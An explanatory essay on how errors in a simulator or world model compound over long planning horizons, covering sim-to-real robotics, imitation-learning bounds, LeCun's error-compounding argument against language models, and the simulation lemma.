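# Planning with an Imperfect Simulator: How Small Errors Compound over Long Horizons

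## Simulators, policies and three kinds of error

Planning in a simulator means using a model of an environment to work out how to act, then acting that way in the environment itself. Roboticists have long done this, and AI researchers increasingly do it with software agents. The model never matches the environment exactly, so some actions that look best in the model are mistakes in the environment. Longer tasks give these mistakes more chances to occur. In the simplest case, where every step has the same independent chance ε of a fatal mistake, a task of H steps succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^H, which falls towards zero as H grows. Whether real tasks behave this way depends on what is wrong with the simulator, and people use "model error" to mean at least three different things.

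*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea of rehearsing actions on a model to Kenneth Craik's 1943 proposal that organisms carry working models of the world in their minds, and to Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990–91, which combined acting, learning a model and planning with the model in one loop. Dyna is a form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards with the help of a model of its environment. Roboticists encountered the problem of imperfect simulators when controllers that worked in simulation failed on hardware. The newest version of the problem involves agents, including ones built on large language models, that practise inside simulators that are also neural networks.

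### A puck on a table

For example, in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) tasked a Franka arm, a common research robot, with pushing a 75 mm-wide puck from the centre of a table to its edge.

The *state* is the information on which the choice of action depends. Here it is four numbers, two for the position of the arm's tip and two for the position of the puck. An *action* is a small change in the tip's position, and the arm takes eight of them a second. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible next state, for every state and action. The *reward* is a number, collected at each step, that encodes the task. Wagenmaker and colleagues combined a bonus for getting the puck to the edge with penalties for letting the tip stray too far from the puck or leaving the puck too far from its goal. The *horizon*, H, is the number of steps in one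 attempt, so a ten-second attempt at eight actions a second has H = 80. Together these make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, and its value is the total reward it collects on average over the H steps. The real table's transition probabilities, P_real, differ from the simulator's, P_sim. The policy with the highest value under P_sim is the *simulator-optimal policy*. Running it unchanged on the real table is called *direct transfer*, but the policy may not have the highest value there. In the puck task, Wagenmaker and colleagues varied the table's friction during simulated training so that the policy would cope with a range of tables, but it still failed on the real arm. Further training on the real arm, starting from that policy, did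 not solve the task in any of six runs.

Other results are less bleak. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) trained a Franka arm only on simulated demonstrations, about 800 per task, and the arm succeeded in 35% of its real trials on average, with ten trials per task. Simulation also played a key part in training drones that outflew human champions, one of the successes that Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) review in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*.

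The main reason not to practise on the real table from the start is time. Wagenmaker and colleagues ran 20 million simulated steps to train one set of policies. At eight steps a second, a physical arm would need about 29 days of uninterrupted pushing to do the same, not counting the time to put the puck back. Modern simulators run thousands of robots in parallel, faster than real time. Physical trial and error can also break things, and as Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, many real situations can't be reset to the same starting conditions. Outside robotics, the drawbacks of real-world practice are different but no less serious. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, describes a machine-learning engineering agent for which a single action (training a model) can take days, and an agent that practises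 on a live user account and could move somebody's money.

Simulators come in two broad sorts. In the hand-built sort, engineers write down the physics and supply constants such as masses, friction and motor strength. Errors come from what the engineers simplified or measured badly. Aljalbout and colleagues list typical errors and their symptoms on real robots. Simulators often treat contact between two bodies as happening at a single point, and then a grasp that held in simulation slips on the real robot. A wrong value for friction or inertia makes the arm overshoot or stop short.

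A *world model* is a simulator learned from data, usually by a neural network. Yang defines it as estimates, made from recorded experience, of how states change, what reward follows and which tasks come up. Nobody has to write down a law of friction, but the recordings have to cover the pushes the planner will later consider. Control engineers also use a middle way called system identification, keeping the form of the equations and fitting the unknown constants to recorded motion.

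Yang argues that learned simulators could capture effects that engineered ones leave out. The evidence so far is mixed. In *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for these simulators, also called world models, policies trained in each of seven world models beat a baseline without that training but did worse than policies trained in the benchmark's ordinary simulator. The scoring also took place in the ordinary simulator, which favours the policies trained there. In a bottle-lifting task on a real robot, training in two of the world models raised progress through the task from 10% to 25% with one and 30% with the other.

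### What "model error" can mean

In one state of the puck task, the simulator predicts that a firm push will move the puck 30 cm, but on the real table the puck moves 28 cm. The 2 cm difference is an error in the predicted next state. Researchers who fit world models usually try to minimise the average error of this kind over a set of recorded transitions, or they maximise the likelihood of the recorded next states under the model, which serves the same purpose.

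*Transition error*, ε_sim, compares probabilities instead of positions. Suppose a certain push makes the puck reach the edge with probability 0.90 and stop short with probability 0.10 in the simulator, while on the real table the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.20. The total-variation distance between the two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½(0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10. Equivalently, it is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any event. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. Wagenmaker and colleagues define ε_sim as a bound on this distance that holds for every state, action and step.

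Total variation does not depend on how far apart outcomes are. If the simulated puck always stops at exactly 30.0 cm and the real one always at 30.1 cm, the next-state error is a millimetre and the total-variation distance is 1. Random variation in where the puck stops makes the two distributions overlap and reduces the distance. Because ε_sim is a maximum, one badly modelled corner of the table can also determine its value, even if the arm never goes there. Aljalbout and colleagues instead average the gap in dynamics over the situations that arise in reality, which can give a far smaller value for the same simulator.

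The *action error rate*, ε, is the chance that the simulator-optimal action is wrong at a state the arm meets during the task. An action is wrong if another action available at that state would have earned more on the real table, given the best possible play afterwards. The formula (1 − ε)^H uses this ε, with the extra assumption that every wrong action ruins the attempt.

A simulator can predict poorly and still lead to the right action. Suppose it gives a push from behind the puck a 0.95 chance of success and a push from the side 0.40, when the real chances are 0.70 and 0.30. The simulator is badly overconfident, by 0.25 in total variation for the push from behind, yet that push is still the right one. The arm will do worse on the table than in simulation, which Aljalbout and colleagues call a performance gap, but changing the action would not have helped.

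A simulator can be as inaccurate as possible by total-variation distance and still produce a successful plan. Suppose that any point along the table's edge counts as success, and that a push which sends the simulated puck to the right half of the edge always sends the real one to the left half. The total-variation distance is 1, its maximum, but the plan still works. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) generalizes this idea. Planning works through Bellman updates, which score a state by the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that the policy's action leads to. Two models are *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and value functions if they yield the same updates, so a planner restricted to those sets can use either model. Whether two models are equivalent depends on the task. If the goal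 moves to the right-hand corner, the simulator that swaps left and right becomes useless. Grimm and colleagues prove that as the sets of policies and value functions grow, the class of acceptable models shrinks until only a perfect model is left.

A small prediction error can also make the worse action look better. A simulator might predict a success rate of 0.81 for a firm push and 0.80 for a gentle one. If the rates on the real table are 0.79 and 0.80, the firm push is optimal in the simulator but worse in reality, because of an error of only 0.02.

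Which of these cases occurs depends on the *action gap*, the difference in score between the best action and the runner-up. If no score is off by more than Λ, errors can change which action ranks first only where the gap is at most 2Λ, since at worst the best action's score is Λ too low and the runner-up's is Λ too high. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) uses this bound to track how errors in learned scores lead to changed actions. The push from behind had a true gap of 0.40, too wide for a reversal even if every score were off by 0.19. The firm and gentle pushes were only 0.01 apart. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out that confusing two actions is more likely when the gap between them is small, but also does less harm. In the example, confusing the firm and gentle pushes lowers the arm's chance of success by one percentage point. A count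 of wrong actions gives that mistake the same weight as one that ruins the attempt, so the ε in (1 − ε)^H should count only errors that make the attempt fail.

However, these are long-run scores, so an error in a single transition can change the scores of actions many steps earlier. Wagenmaker and colleagues give an example modelled on a combination lock. The simulator matches the real environment except in the transitions from one state at the second-to-last step, which can be reached only by taking one of the two actions at every earlier step. The best policy in the real environment takes that action at every step, but the best policy in the simulator takes the other action from the start, so one misprediction near the end makes the first action wrong. The simulation lemma, a standard result, bounds how much reward such a mistake can lose in terms of ε_sim and H.

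In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) produced a reversal of this kind in a learned model of cartpole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. A planner using the original model earned a reward of 176. They then searched for small changes to the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without hurting predictive accuracy. The changes they found cut the reward to 98 while slightly improving the model's likelihood on its validation data. Because they searched for this failure deliberately, the result shows that it can happen but not how often it happens by accident. Their survey of 1,000 cartpole models and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot is more informative on that point. Accuracy measured over the whole range of states showed no clear relation to reward, but models that were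 more accurate on data from expert runs tended to earn more. This suggests that accuracy matters more along the path the agent will travel than across all states.

### Fixed plans and policies that react

An arm can also execute a fixed list of actions planned in the simulator, such as forward, forward, left, forward. Control engineers call this an *open-loop* plan. A policy is *closed-loop* because it uses the current state to choose each action. If the puck slides 2 cm less than it did in simulation, an arm following the list still pushes where the puck should have been, while one following a policy moves to the puck's actual position.

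Being able to react also changes which plans are worth making. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) gives the case of a short route on which an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage. If each is equally likely, a planner that compares fixed lists of actions finds that "enter, then left" and "enter, then right" each succeed half the time, and a long safe detour may well look better. A planner that compares policies can consider "enter, then take whichever passage is open", which always succeeds. Some language-model systems have worked open-loop. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how HuggingGPT plans a whole sequence of tasks from the user's opening request and ignores what happens as it carries them out. A planner that uses lists can become reactive by replanning. In model predictive control, the agent plans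 a list of actions, executes only the first, observes the result and plans again.

This kind of feedback corrects the puck's position but does not change the simulator. If the simulated friction is too low, the policy will push too softly every time, wherever the puck is. The four numbers in the state give no information about friction, so the arm could infer it only by remembering how the puck responded to earlier pushes. Zhu makes the general point that history remains useful in an unfamiliar environment even when the agent can see the full physical state.

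More frequent feedback is also not always better in practice. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) reports robot tasks in which policies trained to imitate demonstrations failed almost completely when they chose one action at a time, but did well when they committed to 25 actions after each look at the state. Part of the reason may be that choosing more often gives random errors more chances to accumulate. A step-by-step policy with random delays also performed strongly, though not quite as well, which suggests that accumulating errors don't fully explain the result. These policies did no planning in a simulator, so the finding applies only loosely to the puck.

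## How independent action errors multiply, and when they do not

Suppose an arm follows its simulator-optimal policy for H steps, exactly one action is acceptable at each state, and a single wrong action ruins the attempt. The attempt then succeeds only if all H actions are right. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of this is a product of H factors, where the factor for step t is the chance that the action at that step is right, given that every earlier action was right. If errors are independent across states and each state has the same error probability ε, every factor is 1 − ε and the product is (1 − ε)^H.

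At ε = 0.01, the chance of success is 37% for H = 100, 0.66% for H = 500 and 0.004% for H = 1,000. For the ten-second puck task, where H = 80, it is 45%. For small ε, the formula is close to e^(−εH), so success depends almost entirely on the product εH. The chance of success halves every ln 2/ε steps, or about 69 steps when ε = 0.01.

Solving for ε gives the highest error rate that still allows a given chance of success. A 50% chance of success at H = 1,000 requires an ε of about 0.0007, and a 99% chance requires about 0.00001. A task ten times as long requires roughly a tenth of the error rate for the same chance of success. At H = 500, cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the chance of success from 0.66% to 61%.

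These figures depend heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose a policy takes the wrong action in 1% of attempts at each of 100 steps. If every attempt contains exactly one wrong action, equally likely to fall at any step, every attempt fails. If all the wrong actions fall in the same 1% of attempts, 99% of attempts succeed. Independent errors give a success rate of 37%. In general, with error rate ε at each of H steps, the success rate is between 1 − εH and 1 − ε, which is a very wide range for long tasks.

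Errors with a common cause tend to occur in the same runs, which leaves more runs free of errors than if the same number of errors were independent. For example, a robot arm whose model has the wrong friction value may fail on every slippery table and on no others. Planning can also make errors dependent in a harmful way, because an optimiser tends to choose actions whose value its model overestimates.

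### What the probability ranges over

If the simulator misjudges a push from some position, it will misjudge that push in the same way on every attempt. If the real table also has no randomness, the puck always starts in the same place, and the policy always picks the same action in the same state, then every attempt goes through the same sequence of states. The policy therefore either always succeeds or always fails, so no single arm has a 37% chance of success.

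The 37% is then the share of tasks in a collection that the arm can complete. If engineers prepare 1,000 tasks of 100 steps each, and the policy chooses the wrong action in a random 1% of the states in each task, the arm will succeed at about 366 tasks every time and fail at the rest every time. Retrying a failed task with the same policy doesn't help unless something makes the arm deviate from that policy.

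On a real table, the puck starts a few millimetres to one side, the camera is noisy and dust changes the friction, so attempts at the same task pass through different states. Some attempts avoid the states where the policy is wrong, and the success rate of a single task can now lie anywhere between 0 and 1. But the results may vary much less between attempts than between tasks, so a hundred attempts at one task can be poor evidence of how the policy will do on the next task.

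When errors are fixed, the chance of success depends on the number of distinct states the arm visits rather than the number of steps it takes. If the arm passes through the same state ten times, its action is either right on all ten visits or wrong on all ten, so that state adds only one chance of error. If a task of 500 steps involves only 50 distinct states, success at ε = 0.01 is 0.99^50, or 61%, instead of 0.99^500, or 0.66%. Neighbouring states share errors too. A learned model with little data from one corner of the table is probably unreliable across the whole corner, so the arm takes roughly one risk by going there, however many steps it spends there.

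### Harmless slips, recoveries and uneven tasks

In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) lists three assumptions behind the formula: a constant error rate, independent errors and no possibility of recovery. Miranda adds that dropping any of them flattens the curve, often dramatically. An exception is the case of exactly one error per attempt, where the dependence between errors lowers the chance of success. How much the curve flattens depends on which assumption fails. In every row of the table below, the average chance of an error is 0.01 per step.

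| Departure from the simple case | Chance of success | H = 100 | H = 500 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1 − ε)^H | 37% | 0.66% | 0.004% |
| One step in ten is decisive | (1 − ε)^(H/10) | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| The agent returns to the track with chance r = 0.1 per step | about r/(r + ε) | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Half of tasks have ε = 0 and half have 0.02 | ½ + ½ × 0.98^H | 57% | 50% | 50% |

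Many wrong actions do no lasting harm. If a wrong action ruins the attempt at only m of the H steps, the probability of success is (1 − ε)^m. The effect of a longer task then depends on whether m grows with H. A longer drive usually includes more junctions, so m grows in proportion to H and the probability of success still decays exponentially, only more slowly. Simmering a stew for five hours instead of two adds steps but hardly any decisions, so the probability of success barely changes. If a wrong action can be fatal at any step, but only a fraction f of wrong actions are, the probability of success is (1 − fε)^H.

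Counting decisive steps also keeps the count from depending on the engineer's choice of step length. An arm that acts sixteen times a second takes twice as many steps to push the puck as one that acts eight times a second, though the task is no harder. If success stays the same, the error rate per step must have roughly halved, so an ε measured at one step length does not apply to an H counted at another.

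Recovery changes the result much more. Let the agent leave the track with chance ε at each step, and let an agent that is off the track return with chance r. The chance of being on track after t steps is

r/(r + ε) + [ε/(r + ε)] × (1 − r − ε)^t.

With r = 0, this reduces to (1 − ε)^t. With any positive r, the second term shrinks to zero as t grows, and the chance that the agent is on track levels off at r/(r + ε). At ε = 0.01 and r = 0.1, that chance settles near 91% within about 50 steps. Even if r is only as large as ε, it levels off at 50%.

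This counts as success only if the agent just has to be on track at the end. A walking robot that stumbles and rights itself still arrives, but a surgeon may be unable to correct a slip. Most physical tasks have some errors of each kind. Suppose that one slip in a hundred cannot be corrected, as when the puck falls off the table, and the arm recovers from the others at the rate above. The chance of being on track then decays exponentially again, but with a half-life of about 7,600 steps instead of 69, and the arm is on track at step 1,000 in about 83% of attempts.

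Fixed errors also limit recovery. In a world without randomness, a policy that makes an error at some state, recovers, and returns to exactly the same state will make the same error again, and it can repeat this loop until time runs out. The probability r in the formula is meaningful only if recovery leads to a new state or randomness makes the next visit different.

Error rates can also differ between tasks. In the table's last row, the average ε is still 0.01, yet half of all attempts succeed at H = 500, because attempts on the error-free tasks always succeed and almost all the others fail. Since (1 − ε)^H is a convex function of ε, averaging the success rates of tasks with different error rates always gives a higher result than applying the average error rate to all of them. The hazard rate, the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far, falls as the hard tasks drop out.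 In this example, it falls from 1% at the start to about 0.23% after 100 steps, when 88% of the surviving attempts are on the error-free tasks. So a falling hazard rate in data pooled from many tasks doesn't show that an AI agent becomes more reliable as it goes on.

Uneven error rates within a single task slightly lower the chance of success. If ten steps out of 100 each have an error rate of 0.1 and the rest have none, the average is still 0.01, but the chance of success is 0.9^10, or 35%, compared with 37% when errors are spread evenly.

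### What imitation learning says about the same errors

In imitation learning, a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded behaviour. Direct transfer has the same structure, with the best policy on the real table as the expert and the simulator-optimal policy as the copy. The copy picks a different action from the expert with probability ε at the states the expert visits. After the first different action, the copy may be in a state the expert would never have reached, where nobody has checked how well it does.

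Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the loss from such errors can grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose the loss at each step is at most 1. The copy has a chance of at most about ε of departing at each of the H steps, and in the worst case it then incurs the full loss at every remaining step. With H chances to depart, each with probability ε and followed by at most H steps of loss, the extra loss is at most H²ε. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some problems do produce quadratic loss, so the bound's growth rate is tight.

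Loss that grows quadratically with the horizon and success that falls exponentially describe the same process. If an arm loses every step from its first error onwards, then at ε = 0.01 it loses an average of 2.0 steps when H = 20 and 7.2 steps when H = 40, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the loss. The loss can't exceed H, so the quadratic bound is no longer informative once εH reaches 1, although the probability of a perfect run keeps falling as H increases further.

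Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which a predictor generates a sequence, using each prediction as the input for the next. The predictor errs at a rate of ε when its input is the correct previous output. When its input is its own previous output and ε = 0.01, it can make about 29 mistakes in 100 steps instead of 1. Once wrong, it stays wrong until a second error happens to correct it, so the expected number of mistakes follows the formula for the two-state chain above with r = ε.

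Ross and colleagues address this by letting the learner make its mistakes during training. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), first trains a policy on the expert's recordings. The policy then runs, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The algorithm adds these labeled states to the data and trains the next policy on all of it. After enough rounds, the data cover the states that the learner's own errors lead to. The extra cost is then at most about uHε, where ε is now the error rate on the learner's own states and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

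The gain depends on u. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is, and the cost grows linearly. With ε = 0.01, H = 100 and u = 5, the bound falls from 100, the largest possible cost, to 5. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the attempt even for an expert, u is as large as H and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger teaches the policy to recover, which helps only if the environment permits recovery. DAgger also needs an expert to label the real states with the right actions, and an arm that has only its simulator has no such expert.

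A change meant to help can bring back quadratic error growth if it creates a mismatch between training and deployment. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) studies a safety layer that replaces dangerous actions with safe ones. If the policy trains with the layer in place, the imitation error grows linearly with the horizon. If engineers add the layer only at deployment, the error can grow quadratically, because the layer's substitute actions can take the policy to states from which it never learned to recover.

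#### When the horizon drops out

For more than a decade after these results, theorists generally assumed that copying from recordings alone brought a dependence on H. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found conditions under which this dependence disappears. Behaviour cloning fits a policy to the expert's recorded actions, and they analysed the version that uses the logarithmic loss. This loss, also used to train language models, is the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the policy gave to the expert's action.

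Their proof considers whole runs instead of single steps. If a deterministic expert and its copy start from the same state and face the same random events, their runs are identical until the copy first chooses a different action. The probability that the copy departs from the expert during its own run therefore equals the probability that the expert's run contains a state where the copy would have departed. The second probability can be estimated from the recordings of the expert, so a small error there carries over to deployment without amplification.

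The copy's expected reward then falls short of the expert's by at most 8R × ln(2N/δ)/n, where R is the largest possible total reward, N is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of recorded attempts. This bound holds with probability 1 − δ and doesn't depend on the task length H. For example, with a million candidate policies, 1,000 recordings and a reward of 1 for success, the copy's success rate is at most 14 percentage points below the expert's with 95% confidence, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000.

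The chance of an error-free run can stay level as H grows without contradicting (1 − ε)^H, because that formula assumes a fixed ε that applies independently at every step. The assumption fails if the error rate per step falls or the errors cluster in a few runs, and at least one of these must happen for the chance to stay level. Learning from whole recordings allows both. A longer recording contains more examples of what to do, which can lower the error rate. A rare situation missing from the recordings can produce dozens of wrong actions in one run while the other runs have none.

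However, the conditions are strict. The candidate policies must include the expert's own. The total reward must stay bounded; if the policy can earn up to one point at each step, the loss grows linearly with H. The policy must also use the same parameters at every step, as neural networks normally do. Using a separate policy for each step adds another factor of H to the loss, so with one point per step the loss again grows quadratically. If the expert acts at random and every step carries a reward, the number of recordings needed may grow with H², even for a shared policy.

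Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, training each copy on attempts of various lengths. With rewards scaled to be comparable, the copies did no worse at longer horizons, and slightly better in BeamRider. The horizon also made little difference in simplified text-generation experiments, though those results were less clear.

*Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn from rewards instead of from an expert. It proves that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, the number of attempts needed to find a near-optimal policy grows only with powers of the logarithm of H if the total reward per attempt is at most 1. Theorists had conjectured that it must grow at least in proportion to H. A longer attempt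 gives the agent more to learn from, and the algorithm reuses those observations to evaluate policies it has not tried. The number of attempts still rises steeply with the number of states, so the theorem does not help with tasks that are long because they keep presenting new situations.

All of these guarantees rely on data from the real environment. Another thousand demonstrations on the real table reduce the copy's errors there, but even another million practice runs in the same wrong simulator only bring the arm's policy closer to the simulator-optimal one, whose ε on the real table is fixed.

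#### When actions are continuous

Counting wrong actions doesn't make sense when an action is a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle. The copy's angle will almost never match the expert's exactly, so ε is 1 and (1 − ε)^H is 0, even if the copy drives well. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) give a simple example in which a learner trained on n exact samples of a smooth function can reduce its average error to about 1/n without matching the function exactly anywhere. The theory of Ross and Bagnell and of Foster and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it requires the learner to match the expert exactly most of the time.

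With continuous actions, the outcome depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow. A deviation multiplied by 0.9 at each step soon vanishes, while one multiplied by 1.05 doubles every 14 steps. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can compound even in systems that do not amplify disturbances the way a pole balanced on its end does. They construct tasks in which disturbances die out quickly, both when the system runs alone and when the expert controls it. In these tasks, any smooth, deterministic copy of the expert can still have an error that grows like 1.05^H over H steps, relative to its error on the expert's data. Over 80 steps, the length of the puck task, that is a factor of about 50. The growth continues up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is.

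The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the learner has too few recordings to tell which system is real. Both systems are stable when left alone, so doing nothing would be safe, but it wouldn't copy the expert. Any smooth policy the learner chooses will amplify deviations in one of the systems. A planner can end up in the same position if its simulator matches one system and reality matches the other, because its policy then looks stable in simulation but amplifies deviations in reality.

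This result is a worst case, and it can be avoided in several ways. A learner that knows the true dynamics can restrict itself to policies that keep the real system stable. Expert data that spread widely enough around the usual path also prevent exponential growth, and so do some more complex policies. In a simulation of their hard case, Simchowitz and colleagues found that ordinary behaviour cloning accumulated large errors. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise, did better. Committing to four or eight actions at a time improved them further, which may partly explain why committing to 25 actions helped so much in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*. But sending no control signal eventually beat every learned policy, because the system settles on its own. If the system is unstable by itself, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential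 growth.

Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions, but the horizon made no difference there. The exponential growth that Simchowitz and colleagues describe can therefore occur in continuous control, but it does not always occur.

### LeCun's argument against language models

The best-known use of (1 − ε)^H is by Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, who applies it to large language models. These models are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the tokens before it. If each token has an independent chance e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. A slide from LeCun's September 2025 talk, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, read "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)."

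Miranda calculates that, if this were so, an error rate of 1% per token would halve the chance of a correct answer about every 70 tokens, and a rate of 0.1% would halve it about every 700. Long correct answers would be almost impossible at either rate.

In the interview published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), LeCun called his main assumption, independence, "very strong". Fridman asked whether the amount of truth in the training data wouldn't pull a model back towards correct answers. LeCun said no, because developers can fine-tune a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but training can only ever cover a tiny part of the space of possible prompts. This may well be a good reason to expect failures on unusual prompts, but it gives little reason to expect exponential decay, because it describes error rates that differ between tasks. If e were close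 to zero for 80% of questions and high for the rest, success would level off near 80% as answers got longer.

The usual reply is that language models can notice and correct their mistakes, so r, as used above, is greater than zero. One commenter made this point in the discussion of *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. A model that reasons step by step may write down a wrong answer, find the flaw and replace it with the right one. The probability of error then rises and later falls, which is impossible if errors can only accumulate.

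Another commenter defended a version of LeCun's conclusion without the formula, arguing that if a model's next-token probabilities differ at all from those of human text, its output resembles the training data less and less as it gets longer. The gap in probability grows exponentially with length. The model must then continue from text unlike any it has learned from, as Ross and Bagnell's copy must after its first departure. A third participant answered that unusual text need not be wrong. The model only has to continue sensibly, not reproduce a particular human document, and there are many sensible ways to continue. The assumption that only one action is acceptable at each state therefore fails here.

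Another useful suggestion from the discussion is that r depends on the kind of mistake, because models see more examples of recovery from some kinds than from others. The internet is full of grammatical slips followed by correct sentences, so a model sees many examples of recovery from them. Scientific papers rarely show the false starts behind them, so a model sees few examples of recovery from mistakes in scientific reasoning. It might therefore be able to write grammatical text indefinitely but still fail to recover from a mistake in a long derivation.

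Language models sometimes correct themselves, which refutes the claim that errors can never be undone but doesn't show how often they catch the errors that matter. Miranda proposes to find out by fitting both the simple formula and the two-state chain with recovery to success rates at different lengths. Miranda is mainly interested in systems that pair a language model with a verifier, such as the proof checker Lean, which accepts or rejects each step of a mathematical proof. When the verifier rejects a step, the system can go back and try another.

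Checking each step with a verifier can greatly reduce how fast errors accumulate. Suppose that 1% of proposed steps are wrong, the verifier catches 99% of those and never rejects a right one, and the model makes a fresh attempt after each rejection. About one accepted step in 10,000 is then wrong, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error rises from 0.004% to about 90%. Unless the verifier is perfect, this chance still decays exponentially with the number of steps, but it now takes almost 7,000 steps to halve.

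An arm that plans in a simulator can use the same method only in part. It can discard a bad plan before acting, but checking the plan in the same simulator does not reliably reveal the simulator's errors, because the actions it overrates also pass the check. Once the arm has acted, the result on the real table provides an independent check, but the arm can't undo the push.

LeCun proposes redesigning AI systems to plan with a world model (Brown University, 2026). The world model's prediction errors can add up over a long plan, just as a language model's token errors can.

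## How accurate a simulator must be

An agent can rely on a long plan made with a world model only if the model's errors stay small throughout. The *simulation lemma*, the bound on lost reward mentioned earlier, quantifies this for direct transfer.

### Proving the simulation lemma

For any policy, the proof compares a run in the simulator with a run on the real table from the same starting state. It *couples* the two runs by generating both from shared random numbers, so that they agree as often as possible while each run on its own still follows the right probabilities.

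In the first state, the policy picks the same action in both runs. Suppose that action is the push, which reaches the edge with probability 0.90 in the simulator and 0.80 on the table, and otherwise stops short. Both runs can reach the edge together with probability 0.80 and stop short together with probability 0.10, so they can agree with probability 0.90. Samples from two distributions at total-variation distance d can be drawn so that they agree with probability 1 − d, and here d is never more than ε_sim. Runs that agree are in the same state, so the same argument applies to the next step. After H steps, they are still identical with probability at least (1 − ε_sim)^H.

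Suppose an attempt earns a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end, such as 1 for a puck at the edge. Identical runs earn the same reward, and the rewards of separated runs differ by at most 1. The policy's values in the simulator and on the table therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε_sim)^H, which is at most Hε_sim. If the agent can instead earn up to one point at every step, the total rewards of separated runs can differ by up to H, so the values differ by at most H²ε_sim.

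So far this compares one policy in two environments, whereas direct transfer involves two policies. Call the best policy on the real table π* and the simulator-optimal policy π_sim. The loss from using π_sim is

V_real(π*) − V_real(π_sim) = [V_real(π*) − V_sim(π*)] + [V_sim(π*) − V_sim(π_sim)] + [V_sim(π_sim) − V_real(π_sim)].

The middle bracket can't be positive, because no policy has a higher value than π_sim in the simulator. Each of the other brackets is the difference between one policy's values in the two environments. The loss is therefore at most 2Hε_sim with a final reward and 2H²ε_sim with per-step rewards, which is the form Wagenmaker and colleagues use. The factor of 2 allows for the simulator's value being too low for the best policy and too high for the chosen one.

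### The tight version

The per-step bound is loose. It treats two runs that separate at step 90 of 100 as if they could differ by 100 points, when only about ten are left to earn. Counting only the rewards after the separation gives, for a single policy, a difference of at most

H − [1 − (1 − ε_sim)^H]/ε_sim.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derived this bound, along with a version for discounted rewards that they prove is the tightest possible. Their worst case has two states. In one environment, the agent starts in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step and always stays there. In the other, it has a chance ε_sim at each step of moving permanently to a state that gives no reward, so the chance that it is still receiving rewards after t steps is (1 − ε_sim)^t. The formula for independent fatal errors therefore also describes the largest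 change a small model error can make to a policy's value.

Earlier proofs add another ε_sim of misplaced probability at every step, so after more than 1/ε_sim steps the total exceeds 1, which is impossible. The difference between these bounds and Lobel and Parr's matters most over long horizons. Suppose each step's reward is at most 1 point and a reward t steps ahead is weighted by 0.99^t, so the total can't exceed 100 points. With ε_sim = 0.01, the older bound on the error in a policy's simulated value is 99 points, and Lobel and Parr's is about 50. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) still uses the older way of counting. It splits the error in each step's reward into two parts. The first comes from misjudging the reward in the states the agent is really in, and the second from the agent being in different states from its simulated counterpart. The proof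 bounds the second part by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of steps, which is valid but very conservative for a long task.

The table gives the most that direct transfer can lose when ε_sim = 0.001. The tight columns are twice the single-policy bounds.

| H | Per-step rewards, 2H²ε_sim | Per-step rewards, tight | Final reward, 2Hε_sim | Final reward, 2[1 − (1 − ε_sim)^H] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
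| 10 | 0.2 of 10 | 0.09 of 10 | 0.02 of 1 | 0.02 of 1 |
| 100 | 20 of 100 | 9.6 of 100 | 0.2 of 1 | 0.19 of 1 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 of 1,000 | 735 of 1,000 | 2 of 1 | 1.26 of 1 |

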